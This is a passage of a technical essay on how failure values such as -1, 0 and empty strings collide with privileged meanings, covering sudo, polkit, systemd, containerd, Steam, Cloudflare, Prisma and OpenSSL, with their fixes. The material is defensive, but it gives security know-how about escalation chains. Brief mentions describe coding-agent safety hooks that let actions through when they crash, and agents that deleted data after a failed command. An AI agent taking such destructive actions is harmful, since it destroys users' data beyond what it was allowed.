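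Version 1.8.28 of `sudo`, released with the advisory, fixed the flaw. A program like this can protect itself by rejecting -1 when it converts typed text into a user ID, before it consults any rule. It needs to check the converted value, because a filter for the text "-1" would let 4294967295 through.

### When a program fails to give up its privileges

Many programs start as root because they need its privileges briefly, then switch to an ordinary account. They often do this by calling `setuid()`, which returns -1 if it fails. A program that ignores the failure continues as root and does everything afterwards, such as running a command for a user, with root's authority.

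This is the limiting case of the hazard. No second call receives -1, so the third condition does not hold. The failure grants nothing new, but it is dangerous because the program keeps the authority it meant to drop. This is easy to overlook because programmers tend to think of a failed call as one that did nothing.

For years, an ordinary user could cause such a failure. Linux limits how many processes each user may have, and a root process that switches to a user adds one to that user's count. According to the Linux manual page *setuid(2)*, the call failed if this would put the new user over the limit. A user already at the limit could therefore make the switch fail in any root program about to become that user, and a program that did not check the return value would keep working for them as root.

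Linux 3.1, released in 2011, removed this cause of failure. The manual refers readers to `execve()`, the call a process uses to start running a different program, for what happens to the limit instead. If the limit now takes effect there, the process has already given up root by then, so an unnoticed failure leaves it with too little authority rather than too much.

The Linux manual still advises programs to check for the old error and describes omitting the check as "a grave security error". `setuid()` can fail for other reasons even when root calls it, such as a temporary shortage of kernel memory.

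A recent flaw in `sudo` shows that the warning still applies. `sudo` can send email notifications, and before it runs the mail program it tries to drop from root to a less privileged account. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35535* (2026) records that in versions up to 1.9.17p2, a failure to drop privileges was not a fatal error. The code, which ZeroPath published, tested the result of `setuid()`, but if the call failed, `sudo` wrote a line to its debugging log and then ran the mail program as root. A tool that searches for unchecked return values could easily have missed this flaw, because the code did check the value.

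ZeroPath says a researcher found the flaw in late 2025 using the code scanner it sells, and `sudo`'s developers fixed the source code that November. The fixed code drops root's groups first and root's user ID last, and doesn't send the email if any step fails. The old code never dropped the groups, so the mail program kept some of root's access even when `setuid()` succeeded.

An attacker still needed a way to make `setuid()` fail. The security firm Qualys later supplied one in *CrackArmor* (March 2026), which describes nine flaws in AppArmor, a part of Linux that restricts what individual programs may do. These flaws let ordinary users change AppArmor's restrictions. According to ZeroPath, a user could use a restriction to block `setuid()`, and `sudo` would then run the mail program as root. Restrictions are supposed to limit a program's power, but this one left the program with more because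 it blocked the call that would have reduced it.

The practical danger was narrower than this suggests. According to ZeroPath, the attacker could run code as root only if the mail program had flaws of its own, and Ubuntu's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* likewise says that the `sudo` flaw leads to higher privileges in combination with other vulnerabilities. ZeroPath calls the result "a real attack chain", but researchers at Qualys built it. Even so, ZeroPath traces the faulty code to `sudo` 1.9.4, which came out after the maintainers had fixed CVE-2019-14287, an earlier flaw in switching users.

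The safest practice is for a program to stop if the call reports a failure, and otherwise to read its user and group IDs back from the kernel and confirm that they are the intended ones. Reading them back would catch the accidental `setresuid()` case described earlier, in which the call succeeds but the process is still root. If the change is meant to be permanent, the program can also try to become root again and stop if that succeeds.

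### Why the conventions remain

A new design could avoid giving -1 so many meanings, but the existing calls are hard to change. `fork()` has been part of POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, since 1988. Returning a different value on failure would protect programs that don't check for errors, but every program that correctly tests for -1 would stop detecting failures. POSIX also requires `kill()` to treat -1 as every process, so a kernel that rejected the value would no longer conform, and programs that rely on it would fail.

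The POSIX standard permits a system to exempt certain system processes from a signal sent to every process. According to the Linux manual, Linux changed its rules on which processes may signal others twice in the 1990s, and the second change adopted the POSIX rules.

Replacing a call is even slower. In *A fork() in the road*, Baumann, Appavoo and colleagues (2019) call `fork()` "a clever hack for machines and programs of the 1970s" and want operating systems to deprecate it. They object to starting a process by copying another, not to the call's failure value, but their evidence on adoption applies to both. They counted 1,304 Ubuntu packages that call `fork()`, against 41 uses of the newer `posix_spawn()`. A system without `fork()` cannot run the existing software.

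Switching to `posix_spawn()` would not remove the risk either, because it stores the child's process ID in an output variable, which has the weakness described in the first section. If the programmer had initialized that variable to -1 to mean "no child yet" and did not check the returned status, a later `kill()` after a failed spawn would again signal every process.

Compatibility is a good reason to keep the meaning of -1 in existing calls, but a much weaker reason not to offer safer alternatives. Separate functions for signalling every process and for signalling exactly one could exist alongside `kill()` without breaking anything. The change in Linux 3.1 was possible for a similar reason. It removed a failure without giving any value a new meaning, so programs that checked for the failure kept working, and programs that didn't check became safer.

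Programmers can do the same in their own programs without waiting for a standard. The supervisor's author could write a function, `stop_worker(number)`, that rejects any number below 1 and passes the rest to `kill()`. The set D would then contain no reserved values, and a failed `fork()` would lead to an error message. Like the handle checks in Chrome and Firefox, this check protects only the program that contains it.

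## Identity lookups that failed and left the caller as root

Root's user ID is 0, which is also the value of a variable that a program has cleared but not yet filled, so a failed identity lookup can identify the caller as root. A flaw of this kind remained for more than seven years in the source code of polkit, the Linux service that decides who may perform administrative actions, and it let ordinary users act as root. Different errors also produced 0 in systemd, which skipped a user name it treated as invalid, and in containerd, which mishandled a user ID that was too large.

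### Why 0 is an awkward number for root

Programmers clear new variables because they may otherwise contain leftover data. In C, one short expression sets every field of a record to 0. That is a sensible starting value for a count or a length, but it is also the user ID of root, the most privileged user, so if a program stops before it fills in that field, the record identifies root.

Converting text to numbers can have the same result. C's standard function `atoi` returns 0 when the text does not begin with a number, so it returns the same value for "maria" and "0". This is the semipredicate problem again, but here the ambiguous value is also root's user ID. Even the text "0" is ambiguous. Blake (2017) points out in *systemd fails to parse user that should run service* that an ordinary user can have the name "0", and that several GNU tools accept "+0" to mean the number.

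The kernel denies an ordinary process's request to become user 0. The danger is in privileged programs that act for other people and must identify them.

### How polkit identifies a caller

GitHub's *Privilege escalation with polkit* (2021), by the security researcher Kevin Backhouse, compares polkit to a judge. Before doing something privileged, such as creating a user account, a service checks with polkit whether the person who requested it is allowed to do it. polkit allows or refuses some requests immediately. For others, it prompts for an administrator's password in a dialog box, which is the only way most people know polkit.

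The requests travel through a message bus, a background program called `dbus-daemon` that passes messages between processes. It gives each connection a unique name, such as ":1.96", and attaches the sender's name to every message, so one connection cannot impersonate another. Suppose Maria, an ordinary user, asks the accounts service to create a new user. The service checks with polkit whether connection :1.96 may do this, and polkit requests that connection's user number from the bus. If the number is 0, root's number, polkit approves immediately, since root may do anything. If it is Maria's number, an administrator has to enter a password.

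The name identifies Maria only while her connection exists. If her program has disconnected by the time polkit looks up the name, the bus has no user number to return and correctly replies with an error. One path through polkit's code then treated the caller as user 0 and approved the request.

### What became of the error

polkit's lookup function, `polkit_system_bus_name_get_creds_sync`, reports its outcome in three places: a return value of TRUE or FALSE, an error variable, and an output variable for the user number. GitHub Security Lab (2021) found that after an error reply these contradicted each other. The function set the error variable but returned TRUE. The user number was 0, because the function collected its answers in a record that it had cleared at the start, and it copied the number out whether or not an answer had arrived.

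| Step | What it received | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup function | An error from the bus | Set the error variable, copied out 0, returned TRUE |
| Function that builds a user object | TRUE and the number 0 | Built an object for user 0 |
| Authorization function, inner call | A user object that was not null | Found that the user was root and approved the action |
| Authorization function, outer call | An approval, together with an error | Used the approval and never examined the error |

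The authorization function appears twice because polkit lets one permission imply another. For instance, someone who has unlocked the user settings in the GNOME desktop can add an account without entering the password again. The function calls itself to check such links between permissions, and only actions linked this way were vulnerable.

Most other callers were safe because they checked the error variable as well as the return value. GitHub Security Lab's *GHSL-2021-074*, the report sent to polkit's developers, includes one such function, which looks up a user in the same way but stops if it finds an error. polkit looks up the requester's identity several times while it handles a request, and Backhouse guesses that nobody found the flaw earlier because the most obvious test would have reached one of the callers that checked for errors.

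In the notation of the first section, s = 0, D is the set of user numbers, I is empty, and A(0) contains every action that polkit would approve for root along this path. All three conditions hold, so this flaw is a collision, unlike the flaws in Chrome and in `sudo`'s handling of -1. An attacker can cause the failure deliberately but never has to supply the 0, which arises inside polkit. The rule that root needs no password worked as intended, but polkit applied it to the wrong person. This differs from the checks in a later section, whose own errors counted as approval.

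### From a clean-up to a two-line repair

On 9 November 2013, Walters (2013) moved some duplicated code in *PolicyKit* into a shared function that returns a user object. This version of the function returned null if the error variable was set, as its documentation specified. About an hour later, Walters wrote a second change that replaced the function's body with a call to the new lookup.

The new lookup fetched the user number and the process number together from the bus, which is more secure than working out the owner of a process separately. Walters noted that the change was "not a security fix", because nothing in polkit yet read the user number that it added to process lookups. But the change also let the function for user objects return an object for root and an error at the same time. The authorization function tested for null, which was sufficient according to the documentation, but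 like Hardy's compiler it became wrong because of a change elsewhere.

polkit 0.113 was the first version with the flaw, and distributions adopted it at different times. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 and Debian 10 never had it, while Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 and Ubuntu 20.04 did. Ubuntu's package carried the older number 0.105, because Debian had copied the faulty change into its own branch, so an administrator who compared version numbers could have wrongly concluded that the system was safe.

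Backhouse reported the flaw on 4 May 2021. The public notice, Buissart's *CVE-2021-3560 polkit* (2021), followed on 3 June and gives Red Hat's severity score of 7.8 out of 10. In Red Hat's bug record, Buissart writes that the flaw could allow any local user to install packages or create new administrators, depending on which services were available. MITRE's *CVE-2021-3560* shows that the US agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 12 May 2023, almost two years after the repair.

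The two-line repair by Rybar (2021), in *GHSL-2021-074*, makes the lookup function exit before it copies out the number if the bus has reported an error. The function's return value starts as FALSE and becomes TRUE only at the end, so an early exit returns FALSE. GitHub Security Lab had suggested testing the error variable in the caller instead. Rybar's repair is better because it makes the documentation true again for every caller, including future ones. It cannot help a caller that ignores both the error variable and the return value. That caller would read whatever its own variable already contained, which might again be 0.

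### systemd and the user called 0day

systemd starts and supervises background services on most Linux systems. Each service has a configuration file, called a unit, in which a line such as `User=maria` sets the account it runs under. If the line is missing, a system service runs as root.

In 2017, if a service was configured to run as a user whose name was well formed but didn't exist, systemd refused to start it. If the name broke systemd's own rules, for example by starting with a digit, systemd logged a warning, ignored the setting and ran the service as root. SecurityWeek's *Linux Systemd Gives Root Privileges to Invalid Usernames* credits the discovery to a developer known as mapleray, who noticed it with the name "0day". Some systems let administrators create names that systemd rejects, so the service ran as root even if a user called 0day existed.

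Chapman (2017) explained in *Github systemd issue 6237*, a thread on the project's mailing list, that systemd read a name as a number only if it consisted entirely of digits. Some readers had taken the example to mean that systemd converted "0day" to the number 0, but a service for the user "7up" would also have run as root, not as user 7.

The maintainers at first defended this behaviour. Zbigniew Jędrzejewski-Szmek, whom Reindl quotes in the same thread, argued that the problem was "An annoyance at most" because creating a unit takes root privileges. Anyone who could write the file could have asked for root openly. He also compared the bad name to a misspelling of the word `User`, which systemd ignores with a warning. In *systemd fails to parse user that should run service*, Steigerwald (2017) quotes a message from the developer Simon McVittie, who explained that a newer version of systemd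 may understand a value that an older one cannot parse. Ignoring the value lets a new unit run on an old system, although McVittie added that this is not appropriate for every setting.

Poettering, one of systemd's creators, defended the naming rules. The POSIX standard would allow a user named "1000" whose user ID is 1001, and he considered it basic security to refuse such ambiguous names. This is a good argument for rejecting the name, but not for starting the service anyway. Poettering accepted that whether to skip the line or stop with an error was open to discussion.

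Sateler had already distinguished an unknown setting from one that systemd recognises but fails to apply. An unknown setting may come from a newer version, so systemd can reasonably ignore it. `User=0day` is the second kind, and Sateler thought there was a strong case for refusing the unit. Another participant, Alexander Bisogiannis, replied to Jędrzejewski-Szmek that needing root to write a unit was irrelevant, because systemd was running the service as a different user from the one in the file. Bisogiannis was right, because an administrator who writes a `User=` line is using root's authority to restrict a service, and the failure removed the restriction. I is not empty here, since it contains whatever the user 0day may do, but root may do far more.

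Jędrzejewski-Szmek wrote the fix on 6 July 2017, two days after calling the problem an annoyance. Burton's *systemd* shows that with the fix, systemd rejects a unit with an error in `User`, `Group`, the command to run or a few other settings. The fix doesn't change how systemd handles unknown settings, so a service whose file contains `Usre=maria` would still run as root.

People also disagreed about how serious the flaw, CVE-2017-1000082, was. OSV's *CVE-2017-1000082* (2017) lists a score of 9.8 out of 10, which assumes that an attacker can work over a network and needs no privileges. Moppert's *CVE-2017-1000082 systemd* (2017) shows that Red Hat closed its record as "not a bug". The score is hard to defend, because an attacker would first need an administrator to install a unit with such a name. But Red Hat's label is too lenient, because systemd ran a service with more authority than the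 service's configuration specified. Ubuntu's *CVE-2017-1000082* (2017) explains that Ubuntu left its 16.04 release unrepaired because units that had loaded despite an error might stop loading.

### containerd and a number that was too large

containerd runs containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need and separated from the rest of the machine. The settings for a container can include the user number it should run under. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-40635* (2025), a number above the maximum for a signed 32-bit integer, which is 2,147,483,647, could overflow and leave the container running as root.

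An overflow happens when a number is too large for the space a program has for it, and the highest digits are lost. For example, a variable with eight binary digits can hold at most 255, so 256 becomes 0. Most oversized user numbers would presumably become some other wrong number, and only a few would become 0. Many programming languages report no error, and the program continues with the new number as though it were the requested one.

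This matters most where an organisation forbids containers to run as root. If it enforces the rule by checking that the requested user ID is not 0, the large number passes and the container starts. The rule in the `sudo` flaw also allowed a number that a later step interpreted as something else.

The entry is dated 17 March 2025 and rates the severity at 4.6 out of 10, partly because an attacker must already have high privileges. Versions 1.6.38, 1.7.27 and 2.0.4 fix the flaw. OSV recommends that anyone who cannot update use only trusted images (the packages from which containers start) and let only trusted users import them.

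### Would an unprivileged default have helped?

All three programs ended with user ID 0, but the weakness catalogue does not group their flaws. NVD's *CVE-2021-3560* (2022) lists polkit's flaw as an improper check for exceptional conditions and as incorrect authorization, while NVD's *CVE-2024-40635* (2025) lists containerd's as an integer overflow. These classifications would give a developer who looked up one flaw no reason to look for the other.

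If each program had started from a user with few privileges, it would have had to establish that somebody was root before treating them as root. This defence would have worked in one of the three cases, helped in another and made no difference in the third.

| Program | Where the 0 came from | Sign of trouble | Effect of an unprivileged default |
|---|---|---|---|
| polkit | A cleared field that the lookup never filled | An error variable that one path ignored | No automatic approval |
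| systemd | A skipped line, which left the built-in default of root | A warning in the log | The service runs without root's privileges, under an account nobody chose |
| containerd | Arithmetic on a number from the settings | Usually none | None, because the overflowed number replaces the default |

Any starting value that did not identify root would have prevented polkit's automatic approval. Kukawka's *fixed compiler warning about uid_t handling* describes an older D-Bus function that already returned a safer value, the "unset" user number -1, when a lookup failed. polkit's code compared the result with a larger-sized -1, and the two never matched on 64-bit machines. Kukawka removed the useless test and relied on the error variable. If a caller had also failed to check that variable, it would have had the wrong user number, but not root's.

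However, -1 is safe only in a program that checks that the user is root. A rule that allows everyone except root would accept it, and `setresuid()` would treat it as "no change", as happened in `sudo`. Returning the user ID of a real account with few privileges avoids the `setresuid()` problem, but the rule would still accept it, and the caller would gain access to whatever that account owns.

The developer Geniar suggested in *Some more nuances to the systemd debacle* that systemd fall back to an ordinary user's privileges rather than root's. Changing the default for every unit without a `User=` line would break services that rely on it to run as root. Using the fallback only for invalid names would be easier, but Neukum objected to running a service as any user other than the one in the file, with root being the worst choice. For example, two services that fell back to the same account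 could read each other's files while both appeared to work.

Refusing to start the service avoids this and makes the mistake visible. In *User=0day considered harmful in systemd*, zuki (2017) recalls that systemd's old warning appeared in red, several times, whenever systemd loaded the unit. But Chapman wanted errors in critical settings to stop a unit, because people don't read logs.

Containerd used the user ID given in the settings rather than falling back to a default. It has to reject an ID that is too large before converting it. Comparing the container's final user ID with the requested one would also have caught the error, just as reading user IDs back from the kernel catches a failed attempt to give up root.

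## Empty and missing values that select everything

Many calls take an optional restriction, such as a folder, a customer or a date, and act on everything if the caller omits it. If a failed lookup returns an empty string or a null, and the program passes that on as the restriction, the call acts on everything the program can reach. In January 2015 a script in Steam for Linux deleted users' files this way. In February 2026 an empty parameter led Cloudflare to take about 1,100 of its customers' address ranges off the internet. Some database libraries also drop a missing value from a query without reporting an error. In SQL, a comparison with a missing value matches no rows, which is safer.

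### How a failed lookup turns into an omitted option

In the Unix cases, somebody had reserved a number such as -1 to mean every process, but an empty or missing value can select everything without anyone reserving it. A failed lookup has nothing to return and a caller who wants no restriction has nothing to supply, so both tend to produce the same empty string or null. In the notation of the first section, s is the missing value, and A(s) has an entry for every object the second call can reach.

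JavaScript has two missing values. A programmer writes `null` on purpose, while a program gets `undefined` when it reads a field that nobody has set. A `null` can easily turn into `undefined`. If a customer lookup returns `null` and the program reads the customer's number with the operator `?.`, which doesn't raise an error on `null`, the result is `undefined`.

TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checks, gives little protection by default. Psychic's *a note about undefined* explains that TypeScript treats a field set to undefined the same as one the programmer left out. If a failed lookup returns undefined, the type checker therefore accepts it as a request for no filter, although a library can still detect the difference at runtime.

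### Steam's delete line

On Linux, a shell script starts Steam, Valve's program for buying and playing computer games. The script found Steam's location by changing into its own folder and saving the resulting path in a variable, `STEAMROOT`. If it couldn't change folders, it set `STEAMROOT` to an empty string and kept running.

One part of the script reset Steam by deleting everything under that path. The delete line added a slash and a wildcard, which matches every name in a folder, to the end of the path. When the path was empty, only the slash and wildcard remained, and on Linux a leading slash means the root directory, which contains all the others. The collision occurred in the line that built the full path, where an empty string meant the whole file system. The delete command itself has no reserved value for "everything", and the path it received was valid.

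GamingOnLinux's *Steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) shows that a programmer had put the comment "Scary!" above this line. The line quoted the variable, which protects a path that contains spaces but not an empty one. The shell's stricter mode, which stops at any unset variable, would not have helped either, because the script had set this one to an empty string.

The first person to report the deletion, a user called Keyvin, had moved his Steam folder and then couldn't start Steam. PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux* quotes an account in which Steam crashed, restarted and reinstalled itself, and all seemed well until he noticed that it had deleted everything he owned on the computer. The loss included the 3-terabyte external drive that held his backups. According to TweakTown, Valve confirmed that the bug had affected a "handful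 of users".

It is less clear how the path became empty on Keyvin's computer. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* reports that the line ran when Steam's data directory was missing, while Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* attributes the fault to how the script handled its zeroth argument, the name the shell used to start it. Testing for an empty path would have prevented the deletion in either case. Checking that the folder contained a file only Steam installs would have been safer still, because it would also have caught a path that was wrong but not empty.

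### When a list feeds a delete

Cloudflare carries internet traffic for other companies. Some customers bring their own ranges of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. Services that use a prefix can't be reached if nobody announces it. In *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain how a task meant to remove a few prefixes started removing all of them.

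Cloudflare engineers had been removing prefixes by hand when customers asked. The company considered this risky, so it wrote a task that would regularly request the list of prefixes awaiting deletion and delete each one. The request included the parameter `pending_delete` without a value. The server read the parameter as text, got an empty string and returned every prefix, and the task treated them all as due for deletion.

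Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding about how to pass the flag. The task's author presumably thought the parameter's name was enough, but the server needed a value such as "true". No lookup had failed, so this was not a collision in the strict sense. The server's code did contain an in-band signal, though, because the function it used to read the parameter returns an empty string both when the value is empty and when the parameter is absent.

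The task ran for 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it, by which time Cloudflare had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes that customers had brought. Many customers could restore their own from Cloudflare's dashboard. About 300 prefixes had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to restore those themselves. The last came back at 23:03, about five hours after the first withdrawals. (Cloudflare gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, an hour longer than its own timeline.)

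The request only read data, and the reply was a well-formed list of real prefixes, with no indication that the filter had not applied. Cloudflare's tests covered the steps a customer would follow, but not a task that changed customers' data without explicit input. Its test data was also not realistic enough to expose the mistake.

The server keeps prefixes awaiting deletion in a separate table, so it could have offered them at a separate address. A mistake in that address would then probably have produced a "not found" error. Cloudflare instead plans to standardise its parameters so that software can check whether a request is well formed. Many web APIs lack such a check, and the section on experiments reports how often they ignore a filter they don't recognise.

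Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on groups of machines, has a similar convention. It sorts most objects into namespaces, for example one for each team, and its Go library defines the constant `NamespaceAll` as an empty string. If a program fails to look up a team's namespace and lists the containers in "", it gets every team's containers. Listing them may reveal information the program should not have, but it changes nothing. A clean-up program that deletes each container it lists would also delete the other teams' containers, as Cloudflare's task did with prefixes.

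### Three customers and six invoices

Suppose a small business keeps this table of invoices:

| Invoice | Customer number | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | Bakery |
| 2 | 11 | Bakery |
| 3 | 12 | Florist |
| 4 | 12 | Florist |
| 5 | 13 | Garage |
| 6 | 13 | Garage |

Its program looks up a customer's number from an email address, then requests the invoices with that number. For the florist, it should find invoices 3 and 4. But a clerk mistypes the florist's address, and the lookup returns a missing value. The result then depends on how the database library treats that value.

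| Request | If the library drops the missing value | If the library compares with SQL's NULL |
|---|---|---|
| Show this customer's invoices | All six | None |
| Show this customer's first invoice | Invoice 1, which is the bakery's | None |
| Show every invoice except this customer's | All six | None |
| Delete this customer's invoices | Deletes all six | Deletes none |

NULL in SQL stands for a value that the database does not have. Comparing 11 with NULL gives "unknown" rather than true or false, and a query keeps only the rows for which its condition is true. TypeORM's *Handling null and undefined values in where conditions* describes the comparison as always false. That is accurate enough for the first request, but it would give the wrong answer for the third, where negating a false comparison would make it true and select all six invoices. The comparison is actually unknown, and it stays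 unknown when negated.

SQL's convention fails closed here. The florist sees an empty page, but no other customer's invoices are exposed or lost. The failure is still silent, because a customer with no invoices would see the same empty page.

Matching nothing is also unsafe if the program treats an empty result as a passed check. Suppose the business gives credit to any customer with no unpaid invoices. If the invoice lookup fails and returns nothing, the program would approve the credit. The next section covers checks that fail this way.

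SQL has a separate test for missing values, and some libraries translate a null in a filter into that test. If the business had a seventh invoice, for a cash sale with no customer number, the florist would see only that one, which is much better than seeing all seven but still shows the florist someone else's invoice.

### What database libraries do with a missing filter

Programs often use a library that turns function calls into database queries. An agent's tool for finding customer records may be only a few lines of code that call such a library, in which case the tool handles missing values the way the library does.

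Prisma, a TypeScript library, treats null and undefined differently. Its version 7 documentation page, *Null and undefined*, explains that null is a real value, so a filter set to null matches rows where that column is empty. Undefined means "do nothing", so in the page's example table of four users, a search for users whose name is undefined returns all four, and a request for the first match returns whoever is first in the table. A bulk delete filtered on an undefined number deletes every user.

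"Do nothing" is a cautious rule in an update because it leaves the field unchanged, much as -1 does in `setresuid()`, but in a filter it removes the restriction. The same page recommends turning null into undefined in some updates, so that an empty form field doesn't erase a name. A programmer who did the same in a filter would turn a search that found few rows into one that found every row.

The effect also depends on how the filter combines its conditions. In Prisma 7, if the only condition inside an AND or a NOT is undefined, the query returns every row, but inside an OR it returns none.

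In *Have you ever accidentally delete all the table data with Prisma*, a developer describes a program that deleted a given parent's children by matching the parent's email address. It worked for a long time, with TypeScript checking the types, but then the team found the whole table empty. They suspected hackers and Amazon's cloud service, among others, before working out that the email address had probably been undefined. Nobody has independently confirmed this account, but it matches Prisma's documented behaviour.

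Prisma strongly recommends the `strictUndefinedChecks` option, which makes an undefined value in a query cause an error. A programmer who wants to leave out a condition then passes `Prisma.skip` instead. An older copy of Prisma's *Null and undefined* labels the handling without this option "Legacy behavior", but the version 7 page calls it "current behavior". The strict option is still a preview feature that each project has to turn on.

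TypeORM, another TypeScript library, used to have both conventions. Its ordinary search functions ignored null and undefined, so a search by a null user ID returned every row. Its lower-level query builder compared the column with NULL and returned no rows. If a failed lookup supplied the null, rewriting the query from the first style to the second could therefore change its result from every row to none.

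In May 2025, TypeORM (2025) began rejecting deletes and updates with an empty filter, which had previously applied to the whole table. The stated reason was that a badly formed filter, such as one with an undefined number, could change or delete rows by accident. Since version 1.0, TypeORM also reports an error by default for a null or undefined value in any of the ordinary functions, including searches, though a setting restores the old behaviour.

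Psychic's database library, Dream, also reports an error for undefined, but its documentation cites the risk of mistaken identity rather than lost data. When someone logs in, a program may receive a signed token that should contain the person's user number. If the number is missing and the library drops the filter, the search returns the first user in the table. The program could then treat the visitor as that user, who may well be the person who set up the system. The result would resemble the polkit flaw, except that the wrong identity depends on the order of a table rather than on the number 0.

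| Library | Undefined in a search filter |
|---|---|
| Prisma 7, default | Drops the condition |
| Prisma 7 with strict checks | Reports an error |
| Prisma 8 | Drops the condition |
| TypeORM before 1.0, ordinary functions, default | Drops the condition |
| TypeORM 1.0, ordinary functions, default | Reports an error |
| TypeORM's query builder | Compares with NULL and finds nothing |
| Dream | Reports an error |

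Prisma 8 was still a release candidate in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Prisma Release Notes* (2026). Prisma's *ORM client reference* shows that version 8 keeps the old rule for searches but now requires a filter for updates and deletes. With PostgreSQL, a program that calls an update or delete function without a filter does not compile, but there is no further check at run time. With MongoDB, the library checks at run time and also refuses an empty filter.

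The reference doesn't specify what happens when a delete's only condition is undefined. On PostgreSQL, the program should compile because it contains a filter. If the library then skips the condition, a bulk delete would presumably remove every row. On MongoDB, the same code would presumably cause an error and delete nothing, because the filter would count as empty.

The new version does limit some mistakes. Prisma's *Writing data* describes plain update and delete functions that change at most one record. To change every match, a programmer has to call a separately named bulk function. If a plain delete loses its filter, the business loses only one of its six invoices, though it may not be the florist's.

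Searching by a list of numbers is safer than searching by one optional number. In Prisma 8 on PostgreSQL, a search for rows whose number is in an empty list finds nothing. If the florist's lookup returned a list of matching customers, a failure would give an empty list, and passing it on would select no invoices. A search for rows whose number is not in an empty list finds every row, so this works only for filters that specify what to include.

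### The case for "missing means all"

The convention persists because it makes optional filters easy to write. A search page may let staff filter invoices by any combination of customer, date and amount, leaving the rest blank. If the library ignores blanks, one query covers all eight combinations. Otherwise the program has to add conditions one at a time or mark each blank as deliberate.

Deliberate omissions are easy to mark in new code. With Prisma's strict option, the programmer gives each optional field a short expression that substitutes `Prisma.skip` if the value is missing. The marker is a JavaScript symbol, a kind of value that equals only itself, so a failed lookup will not return it by accident. The word "all" would be a worse marker, because a customer or a namespace could have that name.

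However, a programmer facing dozens of new errors may silence them by adding the expression to every field. If one of those fields holds the result of a lookup, the hazard returns, and the expression makes it look deliberate. The strict option helps only if the programmer distinguishes fields that a user left blank on purpose from values that the program failed to find.

Changing the rule causes more trouble for existing programs, many of which rely on empty or missing values selecting everything without their developers having thought about it. That is probably why TypeORM offers a setting to restore the old behavior. Still, convenience is a much weaker reason to keep the old rule for deletes than for searches. People often leave search fields blank, but few want to delete records with a half-completed form, and those who want to empty a table can write "all". TypeORM's change of May 2025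 applied this distinction. It would not have protected Cloudflare, whose mistake was in a search, so a search whose results determine what gets deleted needs the stricter rule too.

### What permissions limit

Access permissions still limit the damage. They kept Steam from deleting the operating system's files, which an ordinary user cannot delete. According to bit-tech, the command could delete every file the user owned on any connected drive. For most people that is the worse loss, because they can reinstall an operating system but cannot replace their photographs.

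Permissions work better when they match the task. If a Kubernetes program mistakenly asks to list every namespace, the request fails with an error when its account has rights in only one namespace, but succeeds when the account has rights over the whole system. The same limit applies to an AI agent's tools. A later section describes agents that deleted data after a failed command.

Many business applications connect to their database through a single account that can read and change every customer's rows, and use their own filters to limit which rows each customer sees. In the example, only the filter on the customer number would keep the florist from reading the bakery's invoices, so a library that drops the filter also removes the access control. Some databases can enforce such limits themselves by restricting each session to certain rows.

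Narrow permissions would not have helped Cloudflare much, because any customer may ask to remove a prefix, so the clean-up task needed the right to remove any of them. Tuber and Trumic describe planned monitoring that will detect when changes happen too fast or affect too many prefixes, and stop them from spreading to Cloudflare's network. This safeguard does not depend on anyone foreseeing the mistake, but its limits have to be low enough to stop a faulty task early and high enough to allow the largest removal that customers request.

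## Security checks whose error was counted as a yes

A security check can approve a request, refuse it, or fail before it reaches an answer. If the calling code tests for only two outcomes, it will treat a failure as one of them, and in several documented cases it treated failure as approval. In January 2009 the developers of OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encrypted connections, fixed a flaw of this kind that let an attacker pose as another server. The same problem can arise with coding agents, where a developer can install a small program to check each action, and the action may go ahead if that program crashes.

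### Three results and a test for two

When a client, such as a web browser, opens an encrypted connection, the server sends a certificate that contains its name and public key. Anyone can copy a certificate, so the server also signs some data with the matching private key. If the client finds the signature valid, it treats the server as the one named in the certificate.

OpenSSL's *Incorrect checks for malformed signatures* (2009), the advisory on CVE-2008-5077, describes a signature-checking function that returned 1 for a valid signature, 0 for an invalid one and -1 for an error. The calling code tested only for 0. C treats every other number as true, so the code treated an error as a valid signature.

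| Result | Meaning | Test used: accept unless the result is 0 | Correct test: accept only if the result is above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The signature is valid | Accept | Accept |
| 0 | The signature is invalid | Reject | Reject |
| -1 | An error prevented the check | Accept | Reject |

Here the caller treats the failure value as an approval, whereas in polkit it was treated as an identifier. In the notation of the first section, s = -1, g is the caller's test, I is empty, and A(-1) equals A(1), the trust that a client gives to a server with a valid signature.

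A malformed signature was enough to cause the error, so a client would reject a well-formed forgery but could accept a signature it could not process. A developer who tested one valid signature and one well-formed forgery would have seen the right result both times.

OpenSSL's documentation listed all three results, so its own developers had misused a function that worked as described. Their patch changes 13 tests in ten files. Eight of these treated only 0 as a failure and five treated anything except 0 as a success, which is the same mistake. The patch also corrects the server's test of client certificates, which, according to the advisory, was not vulnerable.

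The flaw affected clients that used OpenSSL versions before 0.9.8j and connected to a server whose certificate had a DSA or ECDSA key. Certificates with RSA keys were not affected. Many products include OpenSSL, so many needed the fix. FreeBSD (2009) listed every FreeBSD release as affected, and CIRCL's *CVE-2008-5077 (GCVE-0-2008-5077)* (2009) links to notices from HP, VMware, SUSE and Apple. Oracle's *CVE-2008-5077* (2009) describes the same mistake in BIND, a widely used name server, which misread the result of a different OpenSSL function.

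Server operators could do little to protect unpatched clients. OpenSSL advised them to stop using DSA and ECDSA certificates, but warned that impersonation would remain possible until the old certificate expired, unless its owner revoked it and clients checked for revocation. An attacker could keep presenting a copy of the old certificate even after the server had replaced it.

Testing for exactly 1 would be stricter than testing for a number above 0. If a later version of the function returned 2 for a new outcome, such as a valid signature from an expired key, the test for a number above 0 would accept it.

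### An address without a name

MITRE's catalogue entry on unexpected return values lists two vulnerabilities that let a visitor bypass access restrictions by connecting from an address with no host name. A server can use a reverse lookup to find the host name for a visitor's address, then apply access rules based on that name. If the address has no name, the lookup returns nothing.

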